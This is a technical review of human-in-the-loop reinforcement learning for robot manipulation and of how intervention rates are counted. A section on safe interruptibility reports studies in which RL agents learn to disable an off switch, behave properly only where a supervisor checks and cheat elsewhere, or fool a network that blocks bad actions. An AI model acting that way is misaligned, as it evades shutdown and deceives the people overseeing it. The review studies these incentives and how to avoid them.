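If every policy that avoids interventions also does the task well, it doesn't matter which of them the algorithm finds. More precisely, Pronovost's group states that if no two of these policies differ by more than ε in true reward, each is within ε of the best of them. The supervisor also has to leave good work alone, or even the best of these policies may be poor.

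RLIF's guarantee assumes a supervisor of this kind, who would interrupt a hovering lander if the delay hurt performance enough. Luo and colleagues also prove that a policy acceptable at one value of δ, the supervisor's tolerance, remains acceptable at any higher value.

This weakens the guarantee. In the earlier numerical example, where the best possible value was 10, raising δ from 0.2 to 2 raises the last term of the limit from 1 to 10, so the policy could earn nothing and still satisfy the theorem.

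RLIF's successful tests on a real arm fit the assumption fairly well, because the operator would soon have taken over if the arm had held the peg still. People tend to step in when progress stalls, which should generally help RLIF because the robot can't avoid takeovers by hovering. But when Teegavarapu's group had four people supervise two simulated tasks, RLIF failed to learn within the allotted number of steps. Informative supervision may make avoiding takeovers the right goal, but the algorithm still has to work out from late and inconsistent takeovers which actions to avoid.

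### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong had the opposite aim in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). They assumed the designer had already given the agent a correct reward for its task, and asked how a person could interrupt the agent repeatedly without changing what it learns to do.

In Orseau and Armstrong's example, a warehouse robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside then, a person has to shut it down and carry it in, so it gets no reward. If the robot treats these shutdowns as part of the task, going outside is worth only 0.5 on average, and it learns to stay indoors even though the boxes outside are as valuable as before. They also warned that an agent might learn to disable the button that interrupts it.

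In their framework, an interruption temporarily replaces the agent's policy with another, such as one that stops all movement. A policy is safely interruptible if, however often people interrupt it, it eventually acts as well as the best policy would without further interruptions. This must hold for any rule about when to interrupt and any replacement policy.

The agent must also keep exploring, so the definition allows it to ignore some interruptions. The probability that it obeys, θ, must rise towards 1 over time. One schedule proven sufficient for simple tasks is θ = 1 − c/log(t), where t is the number of steps taken and c is a constant between 0 and 1. With c = 1, the agent would still ignore about 7 per cent of interruptions after a million steps. A smaller c makes interruptions more reliable but gives the agent less opportunity to explore whatever they prevent.

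Orseau and Armstrong proved that the standard algorithm Q-learning is safely interruptible under these conditions and that Sarsa, another standard algorithm, is not. Both estimate the value of an action by adding its reward to the discounted value of the next action. Q-learning uses the best next action, while Sarsa uses the one that actually follows.

Suppose each episode ends after one box, going outside earns nothing in itself, and the discount factor is 0.9. For Q-learning, going outside is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, even if a person then shuts the robot down, because carrying the box was still the best action available. For Sarsa, going outside is worth 0.9 when the robot carries the box and 0 when a person intervenes, or 0.45 on average. Sorting is worth 0.6, so the robot learns to go outside under Q-learning but to stay inside and sort under Sarsa. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its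 update uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one the person imposed.

The proofs require the agent to try every action in every state an unlimited number of times, which is realistic only for small tasks. Orseau and Armstrong extended a weaker version of the result to an idealised agent that no computer could run, but left open whether it holds for methods that search for a good policy directly.

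Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that such methods learn to work around interruptions. They tested an evolution strategy, which makes random changes to a policy and keeps those that raise the total reward. In one simulation, the agent chose between doing a task for real and doing it in a simulator. Either way, it could do the task properly or cheat by exploiting a flaw in the reward. Doing the task properly earned 2 for real and 0 in the simulator, while cheating earned 3 for real and 1 in the simulator. If the agent chose the real task, a supervisor first ran its policy in the simulator. If the policy cheated there, the supervisor blocked it from cheating on the real task, and the agent scored −3.

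Q-learning chose the real task and tried to cheat, so the supervisor blocked it every time. Sarsa chose the simulator and cheated there for a reward of 1. The evolution strategy learned to work properly in the simulator and cheat on the real task, for a reward of 3. Langlois and Everitt call Q-learning's behavior arguably preferable despite its low score, because it makes the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor.

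In another test, Sarsa and the evolution strategy learned to disable an off switch, while Q-learning and the modified Sarsa, which ignore changes to their actions, left it alone. Ignoring those changes was a drawback in a third test, where drinking whisky gave a small reward but made the agent's later actions erratic. Q-learning and the modified Sarsa drank it, and the other two did not.

Whether Q-learning takes an intervention into account also depends on which action the computer records. If the data show the action the person imposed, Q-learning ignores the intervention. If they show the action the agent chose, followed by whatever happened next, Q-learning treats the intervention as part of the environment and learns from it.

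### Where the two aims conflict

Using an off-policy algorithm doesn't make RLIF safely interruptible. Q-learning, which is also off-policy, ignores interruptions only if they leave the reward unchanged, and RLIF's reward consists entirely of penalties for interventions. A policy can avoid those penalties by doing the task better, by staying somewhere safe without doing the task or, if it can, by preventing the supervisor from stepping in. Langlois and Everitt cite a case from the Atari experiments by Saunders's group, in which the game-playing program learned to create situations that fooled the network blocking its bad actions.

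Often the policy has no way to prevent a human from intervening. No motion command available to Luo's peg-inserting arm could disconnect the operator's mouse. The conflict becomes serious for agents that can affect their own supervision, and RIFT's pull towards the prior policy would not by itself keep them from interfering with it. Suppose the prior disables the off switch once in a million opportunities. With ω = 0.001, the penalty for disabling it deliberately is 0.001 × log(1,000,000) = 0.014, while the penalty for a single stop is 1. If doing the task sometimes leads to stops, disabling the switch brings a much smaller penalty.

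Engineers can train a policy on interventions without rewarding it for avoiding them. HG-DAgger trains the policy to copy the supervisor's corrections and does not penalize takeovers, so the training gives the policy no direct incentive to prevent them. Alternatively, a reviewer can score recordings of every attempt, whether or not anyone intervened. A policy that disabled the takeover switch would still receive a low score for any bad behavior that followed, though it could raise its score by deceiving the reviewer.

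Some interventions also have nothing to do with how well the policy performs. The warehouse robot, for example, had done nothing wrong when rain led to an intervention. But in Luo's set-up any touch of the mouse produced a penalty, and the same rule would teach the robot to stay indoors. Operators could mark such interventions as unrelated to the robot's behavior. The computer would then record the imposed action with no penalty, and the interruption would not change the policy that an algorithm such as Q-learning learns.

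## Combining takeovers with a task reward and imperfect supervisors

A robot that learns only from takeovers can avoid them without doing its task. The obvious remedy is to reward it for finishing the task as well. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system with such a reward. Like RLIF, it uses the off-policy algorithm RLPD, but it doesn't penalise takeovers. The supervisor's actions go into the training data as experience, and the reward comes from a program that recognises when the task is complete.

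### How HIL-SERL trains a robot

1. An operator steers the robot through the task and collects about 200 examples of the finished task and 1,000 of the unfinished one. This takes about five minutes.
2. A neural network, the success classifier, learns to tell the two apart from camera images.
3. The operator gives 20 to 30 full demonstrations, and the computer stores them in a demonstration buffer.
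4. The policy starts to run, at ten commands a second. It receives a reward of 1 when the classifier detects success and 0 otherwise. The operator watches and can take over at any step with a 3D mouse.
5. The computer stores the robot's own steps in a second buffer, the RL buffer. It stores the operator's steps in both.
6. While the robot works, another program trains the critic and the policy on small batches of steps, half from each buffer, and regularly sends the robot an updated policy.

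The classifiers were at least 95 per cent accurate, but even rare errors matter when a classifier judges every step. If it mistook one unfinished state in 100 for a success, and its errors were independent, 63 per cent of 100-step attempts would contain a false reward. The team collected extra examples where a classifier made this mistake.

The two buffers keep the human data influential as the robot's own experience grows. When the robot learned to insert a memory card into a computer, it gathered about 32,000 steps, while the 20 demonstrations totaled at most 2,000, or 100 each. If the operator's corrections added another 2,000, half of each batch would come from 4,000 human steps and half from 32,000 mixed ones, so the algorithm would use a demonstration step eight times as often as one of the robot's own.

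Unlike HG-DAgger, HIL-SERL doesn't train the policy to copy these steps, so the policy can abandon the operator's approach once it finds a better one. Luo, Xu and colleagues found that the policy learned faster when operators made specific corrections and otherwise let the robot explore. They advise intervening often at first and less as the policy improves.

### What the task reward adds

In the Lunar Lander example, a reward for landing would break the tie between policies that hover and policies that land. Zhang and colleagues tested a task reward on a simulated robot opening a cabinet. They compared the original RLIF with a version that added rewards for success and penalties for unsafe movements. The two did about equally well for the first 3,000 steps, but then the original got rapidly worse. The researchers attribute this decline to the original learning to avoid interventions without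 any guidance towards the goal.

The task reward also favours speed because the algorithm discounts later rewards. On the memory card task, HIL-SERL's policy took 4.8 seconds (48 commands) and HG-DAgger's took 8.3 seconds (83 commands). With the team's discount factor of 0.97, a success after 48 commands is worth 0.97⁴⁸ = 0.23 at the start of the attempt, while one after 83 commands is worth 0.08. Training a policy to copy its operator does not reward speed in this way.

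HIL-SERL's final policies succeeded in all 100 trials on each of 12 tasks, which included assembling parts of a shelf, passing an object between two arms and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower. Training took 1 to 2.5 hours for every task except fitting a timing belt, which took six. The intervention rate fell to zero as the policies improved. These results are strong evidence that the policies are reliable, but the team varied the starting positions only slightly and did not test the policies in unstructured surroundings.

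HG-DAgger averaged 49.7 per cent with a similar number of episodes and interventions. That average includes two tasks where takeovers were impractical, so the team compared against plain behavioral cloning instead. Without those two tasks, HG-DAgger averaged 54 per cent.

With the reward alone, and no demonstrations or corrections, the robot never succeeded on any of the three tasks the team tried, presumably because it rarely reached a reward to learn from. With 200 demonstrations but no live corrections, it succeeded 48 per cent of the time at inserting the memory card, never at fitting a car dashboard, and always at flipping an object in a pan. Corrections were essential for the tasks where the robot had to align parts by feel, but not for the quick, practised flip.

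A success signal can also miss things that a supervisor cares about. In *Res-HIL*, Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues (2026) used HIL-SERL to train an arm to fit a ventilation lid into an opening, one edge first and then the other. The lid ended up in the opening in every test, but in 16 per cent of tests the arm pushed it through without following that sequence, which could damage the parts. By taking over, a supervisor can object to how the robot does the task, which a reward for the end result leaves out.

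### When a rescue looks like success

Luo, Xu and colleagues warn operators against repeatedly making long takeovers that end in success. These can make the critic overestimate the value of the robot's actions, especially early on, and destabilize training.

Suppose the robot moves a peg to the wrong side of the hole. The operator takes over at the 30th command and gets the peg in at the 50th. With a discount factor of 0.97, the reward of 1 gives the operator's first command a value of 0.97²⁰ = 0.54. The 29th command, which was part of the robot's mistake, can get a value of up to 0.53, although the policy might never have succeeded from there on its own.

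An off-policy algorithm has some protection against this, because the training target for the 29th command uses the critic's estimate for the action the policy would take next, not the one the operator took. But early in training the critic has little data on the results of the policy's action in that state, so it probably gives the two actions similar values.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, measured the effect on five real tasks. In episodes that succeeded after a takeover, they compared HIL-SERL's values for the bad stretches before the takeover with the discounted reward that followed. The values were too high on every task, by 0.02 to 0.11. Since that reward included the benefit of the rescue, the critic probably overestimated what the robot could do alone by more than that.

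Their method, PACT, first looks for where the robot went wrong. A small network learns to estimate progress from 20 demonstrations, assuming that progress is steady, so the 25th step of a 100-step demonstration counts as 25 per cent. After an episode with a takeover, PACT marks a bad segment wherever estimated progress drops by more than 4.5 percentage points within four steps. The segment ends when progress has risen for three steps in a row, or at the takeover, so its length varies, unlike the fixed window that Spencer's group used.

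PACT then lowers the critic's training targets for the marked steps. It compares the critic's values for the operator's first action and for the action the policy would have taken. If these are 0.50 and 0.60, it treats the difference of 0.10 as an error and subtracts it from the target for the last step of the segment. It subtracts about 0.02 halfway through and 0.005 at the beginning, where the link to the takeover is less certain. If the operator's action has the higher value, the targets don't change. A separate training term moves the policy towards the operator's action and away from its own.

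Compared with HIL-SERL, PACT raised the average success rate from 58.0 per cent to 82.5 per cent and cut the average training time from 81 minutes to 63. On an insertion task, success after 30 minutes was 90 per cent with the full method, 60 per cent without the correction to the critic, and 80 per cent without the pull on the policy.

It is less clear that PACT's values are accurate. They were 0.04 to 0.15 below the reward that followed, and on four of the five tasks they were further from it than HIL-SERL's values were. The value of a robot's mistake should be lower than a return that includes a human rescue, but this comparison can't show how much lower.

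### How good the corrections are

PACT assumes that the operator's action is better than the robot's. Teegavarapu and colleagues tested this assumption on takeovers they recorded from eight people across three simulated tasks. They trained an expert policy for each task and used its value estimates to compare the two actions. The operator's action was better in only 51.8 to 69.9 per cent of corrections, and the low end of that range is close to chance.

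The team also estimated how many steps the robot would need to finish the task after a given action, and divided this by the number it would need after the best action. The ratio averaged 1.91 for actions in demonstrations and 3.16 for actions in takeovers. If the best action would lead to success in 20 steps, these ratios correspond to 38 and 63 steps. Measured from start to finish, 83 per cent of takeovers made slower progress than the expert policy would have, and 30 per cent left the robot further from the goal than when the takeover began.

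These figures may understate how well people intervene. The expert policy had its own way of doing each task, so a person who moves the gripper round to grasp an object from the other side at first appears to lose progress when measured against it. The participants also had to work from two camera views on a screen. But all eight had experience steering robots remotely, and beginners might do worse.

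The same data show that takeovers are hard to predict, even though they tend to follow stalled progress. A rule based on progress over the last nine steps identified 61 per cent of interventions in data the team had set aside, but people intervened at only 17.5 per cent of the steps it flagged. A rule based on the quality of the latest action did worse, at 45 and 11 per cent. Participants were meant to step in when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress, which may have encouraged them to wait for a stall.

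Other work on real robots also concludes that human corrections vary in quality. *ROVE* (2026) treats takeovers of humanoid robots as a mixture of good and bad data because the robots are hard to steer. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) reports that an operator's confidence and skill vary from one part of a task to another.

### Corrections as guidance

If a correction is only somewhat more likely than not to be an improvement, an algorithm should treat it as a hint about which actions to try. Q-OIL, which Teegavarapu's group designed after studying its participants, gives a small bonus for actions that a person took. The policy then tries similar actions more often and keeps them only if they lead to success.

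An ordinary critic would also credit the bonus to the steps before the takeover, which would teach the robot to make mistakes that prompt a person to take over. Suppose the bonus is 0.025 per step, the discount factor is 0.99, and a person steers for 12 steps. The robot's last action before the takeover could then gain up to 0.28 in value, more than a quarter of the reward for completing the task.

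Q-OIL prevents this with two critics. The task critic learns from the task reward alone. The optimistic critic, which guides the policy, has the training target

task reward + bonus + γ · (task critic's value of the next step).

The last term contains no bonus, so the bonus counts only for the step on which the person acted and does not reward the robot's action just before the takeover. In simulation, success stayed stable for bonuses between 0.01 and 0.5, while a version with a single critic got worse as the bonus grew. The bonus also matters less over time because human steps make up a shrinking share of the data.

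The team tested six methods on two simulated tasks, with four people supervising, and Q-OIL did best. On a real arm, with one person supervising three tasks, Q-OIL's success rates were 10 to 50 per cent higher than those of the other methods, and it needed almost 30 per cent less human effort. The team also used it to improve a large pretrained policy for a two-armed robot. After training, the robot put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in half of its 30 attempts, whereas a version without the bonus never did.

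When the team replaced the human supervisors with artificial ones that made perfect corrections, most methods learned well, including HG-DAgger. Q-OIL outperformed the other methods by the widest margin with the weakest supervisors. Q-OIL also gives a small weight to copying the human's actions, which made learning faster and steadier on the longer of the two simulated tasks.

Researchers disagree about how strong that pull should be. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* adjusts it for each state, keeping the policy close to the operator where the operator is reliable and letting it depart further elsewhere. *OHP-RL* (2026) argues that partial imitation weakens the effect of corrections, and instead uses corrections as reference signals that directly shape each policy update.

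*ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removes the pull for actions that resemble something a person has done in a similar state. The algorithm learns which actions these are from demonstrations and corrections, and the paper describes them as lying inside a fence. Inside the fence, the policy is free to choose the action with the highest critic value. Outside it, an action's value is always below that of a reference action learned from successful human runs, and it falls with the square of the distance from that action.

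The successful runs also train a separate critic to estimate the value of the reference action, and the algorithm penalizes the main critic for any lower estimate. This gives the robot some indication of which early steps lead to success before it has succeeded alone. For up to ten of the robot's steps before each takeover, the algorithm also pushes their values below that of the reference action.

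After training on five real tasks, ReF-HIL's policies succeeded in 91.7 to 100 per cent of tests, and first reached 90 per cent after 18 to 63 minutes. On the hardest task, routing two branches of a cable into their slots, success fell from 95 to 47 per cent without the guidance for the critic and to 77 per cent without the fence. On a gear assembly task, however, removing the fence raised success from 95 to 100 per cent and made the robot faster.

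On the cable task, Luo, Wang and colleagues also tried adding a pull towards the reference action inside the fence. After about 70 minutes, that policy succeeded 45 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent without the pull. They trained each version only once, but the result fits the view that imitation helps a policy at first and later limits it.

### Using the timing and the actions separately

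The timing of a takeover and the actions that follow it can be unreliable in different ways. *Res-HIL* uses the timing to shape the reward and the actions to train the policy.

The method starts with a policy cloned from 20 demonstrations and keeps it fixed. A second policy, the residual, learns an adjustment to each of the cloned policy's actions. The residual starts at zero, so the robot initially performs no worse than the cloned policy. If the cloned policy would move 2 millimetres to the right and the operator moves 1 millimetre to the left, the residual learns to add 3 millimetres to the left.

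The three steps before a takeover receive penalties of 0.018, 0.03 and 0.05, in that order. Only the first two takeovers in an episode count, so the penalties total at most 0.2, compared with a reward of 10 for success and a penalty of 2 for failure. The robot can therefore never gain more reward by avoiding takeovers than by doing the task.

On five real tasks, Res-HIL's success rates ranged from 88 to 100 per cent, averaged over three training runs per task. The cloned policy alone succeeded 28 to 70 per cent of the time. To see what each signal contributed, Iavorskaia and colleagues removed parts of the method on their easiest task, fitting a peg into a hole.

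| Version | Success rate | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 100% | 8 minutes |
| Residual not set to zero at the start | 100% | 16 minutes |
| No penalties before takeovers | 92% | 30 minutes, still improving or unstable |
| No imitation of the operator's actions | 20% | 30 minutes, still improving or unstable |

The actions mattered far more than the timing here, the opposite of what RLIF's experiments with weak supervisors suggested. The task was easy to demonstrate, so the operator's actions were probably good. They also gave the residual a direct target before the critic had learned much, whereas the ReF-HIL experiment added its extra pull to a system that already had strong guidance from human data, so the two results can both be right.

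Three steps last only 0.4 seconds on this robot, which is less than the variation in timing that Zhang and colleagues found when the same person watched the same video again. In similar situations, a person may take over on one occasion and not on the next, so the same action can have quite different outcomes. In GAINS, the method Zhang's group proposed, the critic estimates the whole spread of these outcomes instead of only the average, as an ordinary critic would. The robot then compares several possible actions and chooses the one with the best estimated results in the lower part of the range.

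Suppose a success is worth 10 and a takeover is worth −1. One action returns 10 in 70 per cent of cases and −1 in the rest, an average of 6.7. Another always leads to a slower success worth 6. An ordinary critic would rate the first action higher. GAINS would choose the second, because the first averages only 3.4 in the worse half of its outcomes, compared with 6 for the other.

In a simulated task where the robot had to push three boxes into place, GAINS succeeded 94 per cent of the time, 44 percentage points more than a version of RLIF that also had a task reward. On two real tasks, its success rate passed 90 per cent within an hour. In the simulations, people decided when to intervene but trained programs supplied the corrections, so those tests cover unreliable timing but not clumsy steering.

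Some of GAINS's advantage comes from features other than its treatment of timing. Success on the box task fell by 13 points without the cautious choice of actions, and by 31 points without a change to the training formula that lets the critic learn faster from rare, large rewards. That change would be useful even with a perfectly consistent supervisor.

### The same baseline in different hands

All of these teams compared their methods with HIL-SERL, which had scored 100 per cent in its original tests.

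| Source | Test | HIL-SERL | New method | People supervising training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teegavarapu and colleagues | Two simulated tasks | Did not learn in time | Best of six methods | 4 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Simulated box task | 27% | 94% | Not reported |
| Luo, Wang and colleagues | Five real tasks | 0–17% | 92–100% | Not reported |
| Iavorskaia and colleagues | Five real tasks | 0–100% | 88–100% | Not reported |
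| Liu and colleagues | Five real tasks | 10–85% | 63–95% | Not reported |

In the ReF-HIL tests, HG-DAgger beat HIL-SERL on all five tasks. At pushing a block into position, for example, HG-DAgger succeeded 87 per cent of the time and HIL-SERL 17 per cent. The original HIL-SERL study had found that HIL-SERL did better than HG-DAgger.

Training time probably explains part of the difference. Iavorskaia and colleagues allowed 20 to 45 minutes per task, whereas HIL-SERL originally needed one to six hours. But Liu and colleagues trained HIL-SERL for 143 minutes on an assembly task, and it still succeeded only 10 per cent of the time. The robots and tasks also differed, and a team usually knows how to tune its own method better than someone else's.

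The operators may also affect the results. HIL-SERL depends on people making short corrections and avoiding long rescues, so it could do well with one operator and badly with another. None of these studies tested this by varying how operators intervened. The new methods clearly learn faster than HIL-SERL when the teams that built them run the experiments, but the size of their lead could change considerably with different operators.

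## How interventions are counted and what a falling rate shows

An operator's habits affect both the intervention rate and the policy's final success, yet most of these teams plot the rate as a sign of progress. They also measure the rate in different units, and the choice of unit can change which method appears to need the least help.

### Steps, metres and hours

For each HIL-SERL episode, Luo, Xu and colleagues divide the number of steps under human control by the total, then plot the average over 20 episodes. Luo, Wang and colleagues do the same for ReF-HIL. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of safety in robot manipulation, gives a similar general definition that also covers steps on which the robot has stopped or is asking for help.

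Averaging the human's share of steps over episodes gives short and long episodes equal weight. Suppose a robot finishes one episode alone in 50 steps, and a person steers for 100 of the 200 steps in the next. The average of the two shares, 0 and 50 per cent, is 25 per cent, but the person controlled 100 of the 250 steps, or 40 per cent. If episodes that need help tend to run longer, averaging by episode makes the human's share look smaller.

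A 20-episode average can also reach zero by luck. A robot that needs help in one episode out of ten has about a one-in-eight chance of completing 20 in a row without help.

Engineers often measure the distance or time between interventions for mobile robots, as Kahn's group did with its pavement robot. *Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots* (2025) uses both measures, taken from research on self-driving cars. The robots walked on their own for more than 80 per cent of the distance and more than 90 per cent of the mission time. In most interventions, a person drove the robot by hand for less than 20 seconds or less than 5 metres.

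If those two shares were exact, the operators covered 20 per cent of the distance in 10 per cent of the time, so human help looks twice as large when measured by distance as when measured by time. The robots would have moved more than twice as fast under manual control as on their own, perhaps because they were slow or stood still when no one was controlling them.

The team left out missions without interventions when it studied how the gaps between interventions varied. Such missions are awkward to include because an hour without an intervention shows only that the gap was at least an hour. But leaving them out makes the typical gap look shorter than it was.

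*Habilis-β* (2026) describes a test, usually an hour long, for robots that repeat one task, as they would in a factory. The team resets the scene only when necessary, so small errors can build up from one cycle to the next. The team counts an intervention whenever the robot exceeds the cycle's time limit and someone has to reset it. On a real robot, they also count an operator's decision to abort, for example with an emergency stop.

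This definition leaves less to the operator's judgement, but the intervention rate depends on the time limit. A robot that gets stuck in every cycle would need 60 interventions an hour with a one-minute limit and 30 with a two-minute limit.

Counting interventions per hour also penalises faster robots. In the HIL-SERL experiments, an attempt took 5.4 seconds on average with HIL-SERL's policies and 9.6 seconds with HG-DAgger's, which is about 667 and 375 attempts an hour, ignoring resets. If both robots needed help in one attempt out of 100, the faster one would need nearly seven interventions an hour and the slower one fewer than four, although they would be equally reliable.

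### The peg task in different units

The effect of the unit is especially clear in the data Hoque and colleagues published from training on the simulated peg task. They report averages for successful episodes and totals for all 10,000 steps that each method ran.

| Method | Interventions per successful episode | Human actions per successful episode | Human share of steps in successful episodes | Interventions in 10,000 steps | Human actions in 10,000 steps |
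|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.88 | 43.6 | 42% | 84 | 4,153 |
| LazyDAgger | 1.46 | 13.2 | 11% | 82 | 996 |
| HG-DAgger | 1.49 | 20.3 | 17% | 124 | 1,705 |
| SafeDAgger | 3.89 | 19.8 | 18% | 334 | 1,540 |

ThriftyDAgger needed the fewest interventions per successful episode, but each one lasted a long time, so its share of steps under human control was more than twice that of any other method.

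The burden formula combines the two counts by counting each switch to human control and back as L timesteps. Per successful episode, the burden is 3.89L + 19.8 for SafeDAgger and 0.88L + 43.6 for ThriftyDAgger, so ThriftyDAgger has the lower burden only if L is more than about 8. For ThriftyDAgger to have a lower burden than HG-DAgger, L has to be more than 38, and for it to have a lower burden than LazyDAgger, more than 52.

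In the study with three robots, participants using ThriftyDAgger took about two seconds per action. At that pace, eight timesteps take 16 seconds and 52 take nearly two minutes. Someone who has to put down other work might well lose 16 seconds to an interruption, but two minutes is a lot. A person already watching the robot would lose much less.

Hoque and colleagues left failed episodes out of the averages because a failed attempt usually runs to the 175-step limit, which distorts the number of actions. But the averages therefore omit the time the person spent on those attempts. Even with the person's help, SafeDAgger failed in 25 of its 73 training episodes and LazyDAgger in 30 of 67.

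Over the full 10,000 steps, the switch length at which ThriftyDAgger and SafeDAgger take equal human time rises from 8 to about 10 timesteps. LazyDAgger made slightly fewer interventions than ThriftyDAgger and needed far fewer human actions, so it took less total human time however long a switch takes. But it completed 37 tasks to ThriftyDAgger's 76. Per completed task, LazyDAgger needed 2.2 interventions and 27 human actions, and ThriftyDAgger needed 1.1 and 55, so ThriftyDAgger takes less human time once a switch takes more than about 25 timesteps.

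A manager scheduling operators would want the number of interventions per hour or per 10,000 steps, while one who wants to know how much human help each finished task takes would want the number per completed task. Neither count measures how well the policy performs without help. ThriftyDAgger's policy, for example, had the highest human share during training and also the best success rate afterwards without help.

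### Fewer faults or fewer catches

Even when the unit stays the same, the rate can fall because the supervisor steps in less readily. HIL-SERL's operators did this to let the policy explore. Luo, Xu and colleagues took the falling rate as a sign that the policies were improving, but the operators' approach alone would have caused some decline.

*Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* describes a procedure under which the intervention rate can fall even if the policy learns nothing. The operator completes the first three to five episodes entirely by hand. After that, if the robot goes badly wrong, the operator leaves it alone until time runs out. The operator completes another whole episode only after five failures in a row. If the policy went badly wrong every time, the share of episodes under human control would still drop from 100 per cent to one in six, or 17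 per cent.

A robot can still fail when its intervention rate is zero. In one ReF-HIL run on the cable task, the operator stopped intervening after about 70 minutes, but the policy still failed in 10 per cent of its attempts.

Supervisors can also start to miss faults as their attention fades or they come to trust the policy. The number of interventions an hour is roughly the number of faults an hour multiplied by the share that the supervisor notices and acts on. If a robot makes six faults an hour and the supervisor notices and acts on 80 per cent of them, the rate is about 4.8 interventions an hour. That rate would halve if the robot made only three faults an hour, or if it still made six and the supervisor caught only 40 per cent of the six.

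| | Faults per hour | Share noticed | Interventions per hour | Unnoticed faults per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 6 | 80% | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| The robot makes half as many faults | 3 | 80% | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| The supervisor notices half as many | 6 | 40% | 2.4 | 3.6 |

The intervention log looks the same in the last two rows, but the robot makes six times as many unnoticed faults in the last.

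When a program decides when to call for help, the number of interventions depends on the program's sensitivity rather than the supervisor's attention. *ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that lets several robots work at once. A failure detector compares each robot's current attempt with demonstrations and calls a person if the mismatch exceeds a threshold. The robot can then return to an earlier position while the person restores the scene, for instance by picking up a fallen mug, before taking control and correcting the mistake.

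The team compared ARMADA with Sirius, a method that needs someone to watch throughout and gives extra weight to human corrections in training. Over three rounds of testing, with training between them, the human intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points with ARMADA and by 8.8 points with Sirius.

A fall in percentage points is hard to interpret without the starting and ending rates. ARMADA's rate started higher than Sirius's because rewinding requires more human work, so it had further to fall. Suppose ARMADA had started at 60 per cent and Sirius at 20. ARMADA would have ended at 36.7 per cent and Sirius at 11.2. ARMADA would still have needed about three times as much help, and its rate would have fallen by a smaller fraction.

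The detector's sensitivity may also have changed between rounds. Yu, Lv and colleagues used 30 attempts in each round to reset its threshold, then kept it fixed for 30 more. On the mug task, the detector missed 22 per cent of failed attempts and raised a false alarm in 18 per cent of successful ones. If the miss rate had risen from round to round, requests for help would have fallen even if the robots had not improved.

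That is unlikely to be the main explanation, because ARMADA's success rate also rose by 25.9 per cent on average, more than four times the gain with Sirius. The rise in success is better evidence of progress than the fall in interventions.

### When the work gets harder

An intervention rate also depends on which situations the robot faces. *Mulligan* (Ankile, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that failures can cluster in a few of them. One policy tested in simulation succeeded 86 per cent of the time, but about 95 per cent of its failures came from the hardest quarter of its starting positions.

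Their method, also called Mulligan, uses this to save the operator's time. In each round of training, many attempts begin from positions where the policy has just failed, and the rest begin from the positions least like any tried before. After some failures, the operator also resets the scene and demonstrates the whole task from the same position, which shows the policy how to avoid the mistake and how to recover from it.

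The share of steps under human control may barely fall even while the policy improves, because the operator keeps returning to the hard cases. Ankile and colleagues therefore divide that share by the policy's failure rate in separate tests with evenly spread starting positions and no human help.

Suppose a person controls 20 per cent of the steps in each of two rounds of training, while the policy's failure rate in tests falls from 50 to 25 per cent. The ratio of the human share to the failure rate rises from 0.20/0.50 = 0.4 to 0.20/0.25 = 0.8. The policy fails half as often from ordinary starting positions but still needs as much help in training, which suggests that the training positions have become harder. On a task where the robot threads a nut onto a peg, the human share was similar with Mulligan and with random starting positions, but the ratio was higher with Mulligan from the third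 round on.

Ankile and colleagues caution that the ratio also depends on how long each intervention lasts. If the operator in the example had taken twice as long over each correction and the policy had failed half as often, the ratio would have doubled without any change in the starting positions. The ratio becomes unstable when failures are rare. With 50 test attempts, a drop from two failures to one doubles it.

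The raw figures from a cable-routing task show that a fall in the human share can be misleading, because the policy with the smaller fall improved more. With random starting positions, the human share fell from 43.6 per cent in the first round of corrections to 35.1 per cent in the fifth. With Mulligan, it fell from 44.2 to 39.3 per cent. On the same 50 test positions, Mulligan's policy went from 3 successes before any corrections to 14 after the fifth round, while the policy trained from random positions went from 1 to 9.

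The gap between 14 and 9 could easily be chance. But over all six versions of each policy, including those from before the corrections, Mulligan's succeeded 51 times in 300 attempts and the others 33 times, a statistically significant difference. Ranking the two methods by the fall in human control would have put the worse one first.

### Testing the policy alone

The most direct way to find out whether a policy has improved is to test it without human intervention. Any fault that makes the task fail then lowers the success rate, even if a supervisor would have missed it. Such a test also exposes a policy that avoids interventions without doing the task, like the lander that stayed in the air.

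Results from assisted attempts can overstate or understate how well a policy performs. Operators often step in before a mistake becomes irreversible, and Ankile and colleagues point out that some of those attempts would have succeeded anyway. Counting every intervention as a failure therefore understates the policy's success rate.

Counting assisted successes makes a policy look better than it is on its own. In the last round of cable training from random positions, the robot and its operator completed all 100 attempts together, but the policy trained on the results completed only 9 of 50 alone. Luo, Xu and colleagues give the same warning about the success rate they plotted for HG-DAgger during training, since frequent interventions had helped many of the attempts succeed.

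In the example with six faults an hour, suppose each attempt takes a minute and each fault spoils a different attempt. The robot would succeed alone in 54 of 60 attempts, or 90 per cent. If its faults halved, its success rate would rise to 95 per cent, but if only the supervisor's attention had dropped, the rate would stay at 90. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 90 to 95 per cent at the usual significance level, however, a team would have to test each policy more than 400 times.

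Robotics teams usually run far fewer trials. Luo, Xu and colleagues ran 100 for most tasks, Luo, Wang and colleagues ran 60, and Ankile and colleagues usually ran 50 per policy in each round. Hoque and colleagues ran 100 in simulation but only 15 on the real robot. These numbers are enough to detect large differences. On the memory card task, for example, HIL-SERL's policy succeeded in all 100 trials and HG-DAgger's in 29, so the fall in HIL-SERL's intervention rate clearly came with a real improvement.

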